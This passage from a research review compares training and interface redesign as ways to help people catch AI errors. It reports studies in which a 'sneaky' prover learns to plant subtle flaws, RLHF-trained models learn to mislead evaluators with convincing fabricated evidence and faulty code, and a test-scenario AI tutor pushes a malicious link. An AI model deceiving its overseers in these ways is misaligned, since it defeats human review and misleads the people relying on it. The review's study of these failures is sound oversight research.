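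In practice people see even less, because a blocked agent usually looks for a safer route before it asks. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that a similar system in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that only about 7% of chats include an interruption. Those figures show that users are interrupted less often, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions the system lets through. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

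### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Most of these experiments lasted under an hour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months as part of their normal job. The assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five of its conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

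The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a button to save a conversation for later
- a way to send messages to students
- an update to the assistant based on the tutors' feedback so far

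The filter and the sharing page were the most popular. The filter let tutors concentrate on the conversations they found most interesting, and sharing gave them a sense of community. Both might keep tutors attentive for longer, but the filter can also skew the sample, because tutors may miss errors in the conversations they skip.

With the new screen, tutors still didn't know whether their work mattered, because their feedback changed the assistant only once. More frequent updates might have helped, but the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected what students saw.

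The tutors also had no shared standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. The sharing page helped tutors discuss such cases, but Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply the standard.

The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks on the new screen, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. It could hardly have done so without an agreed standard for errors, which would have required someone responsible for the course to decide, for instance, how much of a solution the assistant should give away.

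## Changing the AI so that its errors are easier to catch

Besides adding new screens and review steps, which don't change the AI's errors, a developer can change the AI itself so that its errors occur in predictable places or its answers are easier to check. The developer can also train a second model to look for mistakes.

### Errors that follow a simple rule

Overseers can learn an AI's weak spots only if its errors follow some pattern. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research that tested which patterns people can learn. In each round of a game, workers saw an object and either accepted the recommendation of an AI called Marvin or did the task themselves. They lost many points if they accepted a wrong recommendation.

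In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost points on small blue ones, and then made another mistake on a red one. The worker realised only then that colour was irrelevant, and made few mistakes from about the 45th round.

Workers did worse when Marvin's errors followed several separate rules and when the objects had more features that might matter. For a given number of features, they did better when the rule was more specific. Random errors outside the rule hurt their performance most. All the workers eventually made the best choice when Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the rule, but only about half did when it also made random errors on other objects, and they barely improved with practice.

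A developer choosing between two equally accurate models should therefore prefer the one whose errors are easier to describe. But Marvin's objects had only a few features, whereas a language model answers questions on any subject. Its errors may be too scattered to fit a simple rule, as they seemed to be in the real model that Mozannar and colleagues examined.

### Updates that don't introduce new errors

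When a developer updates an AI, an overseer's knowledge of its weak spots can become wrong. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 200 of them of dense tissue. The old version gets 100 scans wrong, all of them dense. An overseer who knows this examines every dense scan, catches 80% of the errors there, and accepts the other 800 readings unchecked. The developer can release either of two updates:

| Version | Accuracy | Errors on dense scans | Errors on other scans | Errors the overseer misses |
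|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Update A | 94% | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Update B | 92.5% | 75 | 0 | 15 |

Update A is the most accurate version, but more than twice as many errors reach patients as before, because most of its errors are on scans where the overseer has learned to trust the AI. Update B is compatible with what the overseer knows about when to trust the AI.

Ordinary training would favour update A, because it makes fewer errors in total. Training for compatibility adds a penalty for new errors, meaning errors on cases that the old version got right:

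training loss = all errors + λ × new errors

The developer chooses λ, the size of the penalty. If all the remaining errors on dense scans are ones that the old version also made, update A scores 60 + 40λ and update B scores 75. Update B therefore wins once λ is above 0.375. (Real training uses a smoother measure than a count of errors.)

In Bansal's experiments, incompatible updates made the human-AI team perform worse even though the AI had become more accurate, while compatible updates made the team perform better. Making an update more compatible usually reduced the AI's accuracy, but the first improvements in compatibility tended to reduce it only slightly.

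Compatible updates help only overseers who have learned where the AI fails. An overseer who checked every scan equally carefully and caught 80% of errors would miss 12 with update A and 15 with update B, so A, the more accurate update, would be better. Compatibility therefore keeps earlier training useful but can't replace it. The alternative to compatible updates is to teach overseers the AI's new weak spots after every update, which takes their time and requires someone to find those weak spots first.

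### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

If an answer is easy to check, the overseer doesn't need to know in advance where the AI fails. But training an AI only to be correct can make its answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to get the right answers to school maths problems. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

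The researchers then tried a different method, in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes solutions under one of two instructions. When the instruction is to be helpful, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. When the instruction is to be sneaky, it earns a reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
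3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, so that it learns to catch the latest tricks.

The aim is for the verifier to accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one. For an overseer, this means a low false-alarm rate and a high hit rate, so the method directly targets sensitivity.

The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. They asked 75 people to judge solutions, again with a limit of 45 seconds, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so they could not have scored well by accepting everything. Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, people could check these as easily as the solutions the model wrote before training, and the model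 solved many more problems.

The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only to be correct, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. They suggest developers might avoid much of it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution clearly, but they didn't test this.

The sneaky solutions show a danger of the method. In early rounds they contained obvious nonsense, but later ones often had a single small flaw. In one, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution's only mistake is to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons when three would be enough. In a pilot study with ten people, accuracy in judging sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but fatigue may have contributed because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month.

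The helpful and sneaky provers were a single model given different instructions, so a developer who releases the helpful one also releases a model trained to hide mistakes. However, such a model could help train overseers by supplying subtle errors for practice drills, since these errors are slow to write by hand.

The method may be hard to extend beyond maths. It needs training problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it only on school maths. It also worked poorly when the verifier was far too weak or as large as the prover.

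### AI critics

AI critics, which point out possible errors in another model's output, mainly help overseers look in the right place and notice what is wrong.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an early critic model at OpenAI to imitate people's criticisms of text summaries. They then asked people to find as many faults as possible in other summaries, with or without eight suggestions from the critic. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted to mislead readers. The writer later judged which criticisms were valid.

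| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With the critic's help, people found more real faults, and the share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed. But because they made more criticisms, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

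Two years later, OpenAI trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model scored highly. The planted bugs made the rankings more trustworthy because the contractors knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

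CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But it also raised many more trivial or imaginary problems than people did.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They helped mostly by removing some of the false problems CriticGPT had reported, though their reviews still contained more false problems than unaided reviews did.

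McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique judged the answer substantially worse than its rating in 24% of cases. Reviewers who saw no critique marked down only 6% of answers rated flawless. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three-quarters of the critic's reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

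Both sets of test code in the study contained known bugs, so the results don't show how often a critic would lead people to reject sound code. That rate matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. Among 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, it would flag 16 errors and 98 correct outputs. An overseer who read only the flagged outputs could skip almost 90% of the total, but only one in seven of those they read would contain an error, and four errors would go unreviewed. A developer can make the critic report fewer false problems, but McAleese and colleagues found that it then misses more real ones.

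### Debate

A critic only argues against an answer, whereas in a debate two AI models defend different answers and a person decides between them. Ideally, each model exposes the other's mistakes, so the person only has to judge which objection is sound.

Results on debate so far are mixed. Kirchner and colleagues summarise a 2022 experiment in which debate did not make people more accurate under time pressure, and a 2023 one in which people judged answers better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a 2024 study, training the debaters to be more persuasive made human judges more accurate. A persuasive debater can also be better at exposing a false argument.

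Most of these experiments used questions about short stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the text, which gave the judges solid evidence. A debate about whether a treatment plan is safe may depend on expert judgement instead, with no quotation to settle it.

### Showing the AI's second choice

More recent research gives further reason to doubt that extra AI output will help people catch errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which simply showing people a model's output was often ineffective. The 2026 study covered a wider range of tasks, including expert science questions, long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and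 the participants were members of the public who did online work.

The researchers chose questions the AI was unsure about. Some participants answered these alone, and others first saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Seeing both answers could, in principle, help people catch errors by reminding them that there is an alternative.

| | Questions | People alone | People who saw the two answers |
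|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer was right | 46 | 43.5% correct | 60.9% correct |
| AI's main answer was wrong | 76 | 19.3% correct | 24.6% correct |

There is clear evidence that seeing the two answers helped when the AI was right, but the gain when the AI was wrong could be due to chance. With so few questions, the true effect in those cases could be anything from a 2-point loss to a 13-point gain. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, so the study doesn't prove that the display helps less when the AI is wrong.

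People's choices suggest that they were only slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. This implies a d′ of about 0.46, though the estimate is rough because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second.

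Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the hardest ones to a person. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but failed on every conversation involving possible deception. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI split the conversation into ten questions, all about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Redesigning an AI to choose what people check can therefore lead them to miss the error.

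Across the main set of tasks, the AI alone was right on 68.9% of questions. People were right on another 8.9% where the AI was wrong, so even a perfect way of deciding when to trust the person would have raised accuracy to only 77.8%. Choosing between the person and the AI by their stated confidence raised it to 69.3%. Experts might have added more than these participants could.

### Training for approval

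The main objection to changing an AI to suit its overseers is that the AI may learn to satisfy them without being right. Developers commonly train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and the model learns to produce ones they rate highly. If people can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, the model can raise its ratings as much by making a wrong answer more convincing as by correcting it.

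In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about long texts and on programming problems. They trained models with automatic scores meant to stand in for human approval. On the programming problems, for example, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

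| Task and source of the score | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All outputs misjudged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. On the first task, people ended up doing worse than guessing. They spent at least as long on the outputs produced after training, so they had not become careless. The trained models produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote.

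*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a reply by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argues that faults in the training caused much of this. The software cut the texts so short that, for roughly 87% of the questions, the model could not have known the answer. The scoring model didn't see the text. The model being trained therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly, and could improve its score only by sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the test with people, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

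Wen's team responded in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that shortened texts are common in practice, and that hiding the text from the scoring model imitates real reviewers, who don't have time to read everything. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

The critique seriously weakens the question-answering results as evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is stronger, because the software cut off only about a third of the problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of that effect. Both sides' results fit the explanation that a model learns to persuade when training doesn't reward being right. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when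 the models were wrong.

Developers can therefore reduce the danger by scoring outputs against known answers, as in the prover-verifier method, or by giving raters a known error to look for, as with CriticGPT. Neither is easy for the open-ended work that people most need help with. Training overseers may not compensate for this, because approval training can also change which errors they see. After approval training, the models' programs contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A reviewer who had practised catching those mistakes in the old model's programs would have been poorly prepared to check the new model's.

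## Experiments that tested training and redesign together

Most of the experiments described so far tested either training or redesign alone. Comparing the effect of training in one experiment with the effect of redesign in another is unreliable, because the tasks, the people and the AI's error rate all differ. A factorial experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to receive training, a redesigned AI, both or neither.

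Suppose overseers catch 40% of an AI's errors without training or a redesigned screen, 55% with training alone and 60% with the redesigned screen alone. A group that gets both shows how the two remedies combine. If this group catches 75%, the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains. If it catches 60%, training adds nothing once the screen is redesigned, and an employer could skip it. If it catches 85%, each remedy makes the other more effective. Statisticians call any departure from simple addition an interaction.

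Few studies have put training and redesign in one experiment, and they disagree about which works better.

### General lessons, prompts and explanations

The earliest of these experiments is the flight simulation in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It also tested a redesign, which Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail. The 144 students worked alone or in crews of two. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and displayed an instruction for each, but it failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Participants knew that the gauges and map were always right, so they could detect a wrong instruction by looking at another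 part of the screen.

The students received one of three kinds of training. Some were told that they *could* check the aid's instructions, and others were told that they *must*. The rest were told that they must check and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The word "Verify" appeared with every instruction for half of the crews and solo sessions.

Participants who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could check. The word "Verify" made no significant difference. Adding a second crew member also made no significant difference, though the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work through as well. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

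Training therefore did better than redesign, but the redesign was very weak. "Verify" appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike, so it didn't help participants decide which ones to check, and it repeated what most of them had already heard. The experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit, with only 48 crews or individuals on each side of the comparison.

The lesson's benefit is also uncertain because it may have made participants more suspicious of the aid in general. Skitka gives no figures for how often trained participants ignored *correct* instructions. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also emphasises the two kinds of error.

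In a companion experiment in the NASA report, 80 students did the same task, some with the aid and some without it. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. Taking the aid away would have almost eliminated these omission errors, but it would also have lowered overall accuracy, because students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

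Another experiment found the opposite, that redesign helped and training did not. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) asked 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones. An AI-based app classified each mushroom from a picture. Some participants also saw explanations, which highlighted what had influenced the app and gave examples for comparison. Separately, some received a lesson on how the AI worked.

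People who saw the explanations picked better, and their trust in the app was better calibrated. Neither the lesson nor people's existing knowledge of mushrooms or AI affected performance. The paper's abstract doesn't mention an interaction between the lesson and the explanations.

In both experiments, the remedy with more useful content worked better, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. Leichtmann and colleagues' training taught people how the AI worked, which doesn't help anyone decide whether the mushroom in front of them is poisonous, while their explanations were about that mushroom. Skitka's lesson described the mistakes people make with an aid and how to avoid them, whereas the word on the screen was the same every time.

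### Tutorials and highlights for fake reviews

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested much fuller tutorials in three experiments with 480 people each. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had only imagined a stay. A simple statistical model classified 86.3% of the reviews correctly, partly by using patterns that people might not expect. For example, fake reviews mention "Chicago" more often, because people who imagine a stay there tend to name the city instead of particular places.

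In the experiment on tutorials alone, participants studied a list of guidelines, ten reviews with the model's most important words highlighted, or both. They then judged 20 reviews without help and got about 60% right, whichever tutorial they had taken. Participants did better with each of the five versions than with no tutorial, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Even so, 73.8% of participants called the tutorials useful.

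In the next experiment everyone took a tutorial, and most participants also had live help. Red and green highlights, which showed whether the model associated a word with fake or genuine reviews, brought accuracy to around 70%. Blue highlights, which showed that a word mattered but not which answer it pointed to, did not significantly help. Adding the model's verdict, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy to the red and green highlights did not significantly improve accuracy further.

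Live help raised accuracy by about ten points among people who had taken a tutorial. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the help would have worked as well without the tutorial. Lai and Tan had reported similar accuracy in earlier work with live help and only minimal examples, which suggests that the tutorial added little. But this inference relies on comparing separate experiments, which a factorial design is meant to avoid.

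The last experiment did include untrained people, since only half of the participants took a tutorial. Every participant saw one of three kinds of highlights while judging the reviews. The tutorial accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy, and the kind of highlight accounted for about 13%.

Those percentages don't show that redesign beats training. Every participant had highlights of some kind, so the 13% measures the difference between better and worse highlights, not the benefit of having them. One of the three kinds also used a single colour, like the blue highlights that had barely helped before, so much of the 13% may come from that difference in colour alone.

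Two kinds of highlights came from BERT, a more complex language model that was right 90.9% of the time. People did better with highlights from the simple model, even though it was less accurate. This resembles Bansal's finding that people working with the most accurate AI don't always get the best results.

For oversight, the larger problem is that the tutorials did not teach people about the AI's mistakes. The model had classified all ten example reviews correctly, so the examples showed none of its errors. In the final experiment, participants didn't see its verdicts on the test reviews, so they had no AI answer to accept or reject. Someone who learned the model's patterns perfectly would repeat its errors instead of catching them. Lai and colleagues recognise part of this problem and recommend that tutorials explain a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

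### The same rules taught in advance or shown on screen

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison so far in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They produced a set of rules about when to follow an AI, taught the rules to some people beforehand and displayed them to others during the work. Training and redesign therefore conveyed the same information, so the comparison avoids the largest source of unfairness in the other experiments.

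Their method finds the rules automatically, in three steps:

1. The researchers collect people's answers with and without the AI, and record when they choose to use its answer.
2. An algorithm arranges the cases so that similar ones lie close together. It then searches for regions, groups of neighbouring cases in which people would do better if they always used the AI's answer, or always ignored it.
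3. A language model describes each region in words. The algorithm looks for cases outside the region that fit the description and cases inside it that don't, and the language model revises the description to deal with them.

Suppose one region contains 200 photographs of quiet highways at night. People with the AI's advice misjudge 60 of them but would misjudge only 40 if they ignored it. The rule "ignore the AI on quiet highways at night" would then prevent 20 errors. The algorithm looks for the regions where a rule would prevent the most errors.

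The revision in the last step matters because a language model can easily overlook what sets a region apart. In an example from the paper, the first description of a region covered highways at night in various kinds of weather but left out that the roads were empty. The captions mentioned cars only when there were some. Comparing the region with busy city streets revealed this difference.

Onboarding, the training phase before use, then gave people one lesson for each region. As in Mozannar's 2021 method, they tried an example and got feedback, but they read a ready-made rule instead of writing their own. They also saw how well people and the AI did in that region, and at the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The redesign showed a region's rule beside the AI's answer whenever a case fell into that region.

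The researchers tested both training and redesign on two tasks. In one, participants decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with advice from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice and a one-sentence explanation from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the average time per case.

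| | Traffic lights: correct | Traffic lights: time | Exam questions: correct | Exam questions: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 s | 52.8% | 30.6 s |
| Person with the AI's advice | 77.2% | 7.8 s | 75.0% | 23.6 s |
| Advice after onboarding | 82.6% | 5.9 s | 74.4% | 21.0 s |
| Advice with on-screen rules | 81.4% | 8.7 s | 69.8% | 29.5 s |
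| Advice with both | 79.9% | 7.6 s | 73.7% | 22.9 s |

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only onboarding on the traffic-light task did significantly better than the AI's advice alone. They never tested onboarding against the on-screen rules, so this result doesn't show that training works better than redesign. The two differed by only 1.2 points on traffic lights. Judging by the published margins of error, the true difference could be anything from about 3 points in favour of the on-screen rules to nearly 6 in favour of onboarding.

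On the exam questions, the on-screen rules may even have done harm, though the drop of about five points could be due to chance. Some of the rules were poor. One example in the paper is a warning that the AI is often wrong about "different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which is too broad to be much use. This warning appears beside a question about which trait a child could inherit from their father, with a recommendation to ignore the AI's correct answer, a gap between the teeth.

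The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. On traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so knowing whom to trust in each case could help. On the exam questions, the AI was 20 points ahead, so overruling it would usually be a mistake. Mozannar and colleagues also suspect that GPT-3.5's explanations were too convincing for the lessons to overcome.

On traffic lights, onboarding alone added 5.4 points and the on-screen rules alone added 4.2. The group given both reached 79.9%, which was lower than with either alone and 6.9 points below the 86.8% predicted by adding the two gains. A rough calculation from the margins of error suggests that this shortfall from the prediction is larger than chance would usually produce, although the researchers did not test for an interaction.

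One possible explanation is that people given both onboarding and on-screen rules deferred too much to the AI. They pressed the button to use its answer on 66.5% of photographs, compared with 25.5% after onboarding alone, and were about as accurate as the AI by itself. But on-screen rules without onboarding raised the use of that button only slightly, from 16.5% to 21.4%, so it isn't clear why adding them to onboarding had such a large effect.

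All participants, including the basic group, did a few practice cases and read a summary of the AI's accuracy that covered the kinds of case on which it did unusually well or badly. The experiment therefore measures what lessons about regions add to a general briefing. A simpler onboarding, which used examples with feedback but no written rules, reached 80.4% on traffic lights. This is close to the 82.6% reached with written rules, so it is uncertain whether writing the rules down helps.

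These percentages also don't measure how many of the AI's errors people caught. Each participant judged 20 photographs, and the AI would have got about four of them wrong. A gain of 5.4 points means roughly one more correct answer in 20, which could come from catching an AI error or from no longer overruling the AI when it was right.

### Accuracy ratings for trained physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a newer trial that tested whether a redesign still helps people who have already had training. In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with 20 hours of AI-literacy training scored 14 points lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. The newer trial used a similar set-up, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations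 contained serious planted errors.

A randomly chosen group of physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% CI, 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 15 points higher.

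The trial is good evidence that redesign can still help after training of this kind. It can't show whether training or redesign works better, because everyone had the training. The same physicians also saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in a hospital. ChatGPT hadn't made these mistakes, so other language models had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT does make a mistake, models trained on similar material may make the same one, and the traffic light would then show green.

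### Why there is no clear winner

The table brings together the results. For the fake reviews, it uses only the experiment that included untrained people.

| Experiment | People | Effect of training | Effect of redesign | Both together | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight simulation | 144 students | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6; no effect on missed events | "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either error | No significant extra effect on missed events | AI errors that got through |
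| Lai and colleagues, fake reviews | 480 online workers | Tutorial raised accuracy (5% of the variation) | Better highlights raised accuracy (13% of the variation) | About 70% correct with the best highlights | Accuracy |
| Leichtmann and colleagues, mushrooms | 410 online participants | No effect | Explanations improved performance | – | Picking performance |
| Mozannar and colleagues, traffic lights | 200 online workers | +5.4 points | +4.2 points, could be chance | +2.7 points, could be chance | Accuracy |
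| Mozannar and colleagues, exam questions | Online workers | −0.6 points, could be chance | −5.2 points, could be chance | −1.3 points, could be chance | Accuracy |
| *Behavioral Nudges*, diagnosis | 72 physicians | Not tested, since all had training | – | +7.6 points over training alone | Diagnostic reasoning score |

Training did better in the flight simulation, redesign did better in the mushroom experiment, and the traffic-light experiment showed no clear difference. These results don't settle which remedy is better, because each depends heavily on which versions of training and redesign the researchers chose. For example, a single repeated word is a poor test of redesign, as is a short text on how an AI works for training. None of the experiments compared hours of practice on real AI failures with a display that makes errors quick to check, which are probably the strongest versions of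 the two remedies.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reports three studies in which the best form of support varied by task. On visual puzzles, showing the AI's answer made people more accurate, while adding an explanation only made them more confident. On law school admission questions, people given a language model's explanations agreed most often with correct answers and recovered best from wrong ones. In Bansal's earlier experiment on the same kind of question, explaining the AI's chosen answer had made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Explanations can therefore help in one experiment and harm in another on nearly the same task, so a single comparison of training and redesign won't apply everywhere.

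Only Skitka's experiment counted the AI errors that got through. The others measured accuracy or something close to it, and interactions in those measures can also be misleading. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the separate verdicts alone raised the share of correct decisions by 1.3 percentage points, the explanations alone by 2.1, and both together by 5.1. People were mainly following the AI more often, so the larger combined gain doesn't show that the two redesigns strengthened each other.

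### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would use a factorial design with four groups, which would get training, a redesigned AI, both, or neither. It would test a strong version of each remedy and count the AI errors that people catch. For example, the participants could be radiologists who check an AI's readings of scans.

The training would be half a day of practice on the AI's real mistakes, with feedback after each scan. It would cover both false and missed findings, since the Berlin experiments suggest that practice on one kind of failure doesn't protect against another. The untrained groups would spend the same half-day reading scans with feedback but without seeing the AI fail. Otherwise the trained groups might do better only because they had improved at reading scans, a problem that affected the calibration exercises of Ma and colleagues.

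The redesigned AI would show each reading beside evidence that a radiologist could check in seconds, such as the same area in the patient's previous scan. The researchers should use pilot tests to choose both the display and the training exercises, so that neither remedy does worse just because it was poorly designed.

They would also need to match the two remedies by the staff time each takes. Suppose a hospital group has 100 radiologists who each check 5,000 readings a year. Half a day of training for each radiologist takes 400 hours in total. A redesigned display that adds three seconds to each reading takes about 417 hours a year. A comparison that ignored those added seconds would favour the redesign.

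The test should use errors the AI actually made, at a rate low enough to keep people from expecting them. In the chest X-ray experiment *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, each participant saw 18 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones. The researchers avoided an even split because it could have taught people to distrust the AI by default. One error in four is still far more than a radiologist would see with a good system, so one in 20 would be a reasonable compromise.

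The experiment must be larger when errors are rarer. Suppose radiologists catch 60% of wrong readings after training and 70% with the redesign. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 350 judgements of wrong readings in each group, if every judgement were independent. If each radiologist checked 200 readings, 10 of them wrong, that would take 35 people per group. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike, which could roughly double the number to 70 per group, or 280 across four groups. At two minutes a reading, they would spend almost 1,900 hours in total. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about twice as many people. The time and number of radiologists required may explain why nobody seems to have run such a study.

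From the results, the researchers would calculate four things for each group:

- the hit rate for false findings and for missed ones, kept separate
- the false-alarm rate, and with it sensitivity and criterion
- the hit rate on kinds of error that neither the training nor the display had been built to address
- the time per reading

Researchers should calculate sensitivity and criterion at several points during the test, because an average over the whole session can hide a change. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the criterion (how much evidence people required) changed as the session went on, but only among people who received the AI's recommendations. Researchers should also plan the most important comparison, between training only and redesign only, from the start, which Mozannar and colleagues did not do.

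A second test six months later, with an updated version of the AI, would show which benefits last. Some radiologists who had used the redesigned screen could take this test on the original screen. If they still caught more errors than the group that received neither remedy, they would also have learned something from using the redesigned screen.

This experiment would settle the question only for scans and similar work. To learn how much the answer depends on the task, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on a task where errors take longer to check, such as reviewing a long program.

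### When writing the training changes the AI

Outside experiments, developers can't always separate training from redesign. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google prepared training materials for an AI that grades prostate cancer in tissue samples. Pathologists had asked for practical information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and Google found problems with the AI while trying to provide that information.

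For example, the pathologists wanted to know how well the AI handled difficult cases such as crushed tissue. The team couldn't tell them, because its data recorded the cancer grade of each sample but not these finer categories. Adding those labels would take a lot of experts' time, so the team waited until the model had almost stopped improving. It then used the new labels to improve the model and to describe its weak spots in the training materials.

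The pathologists also worried much more about tumours the AI missed than about healthy tissue it wrongly marked. They expected to notice a false mark when they reviewed it, but nothing would draw their attention to a missed tumour. The team therefore adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours. Skitka's training did nothing to reduce this kind of failure, in which people overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. The team also collected more examples of the cases that pathologists found hardest.

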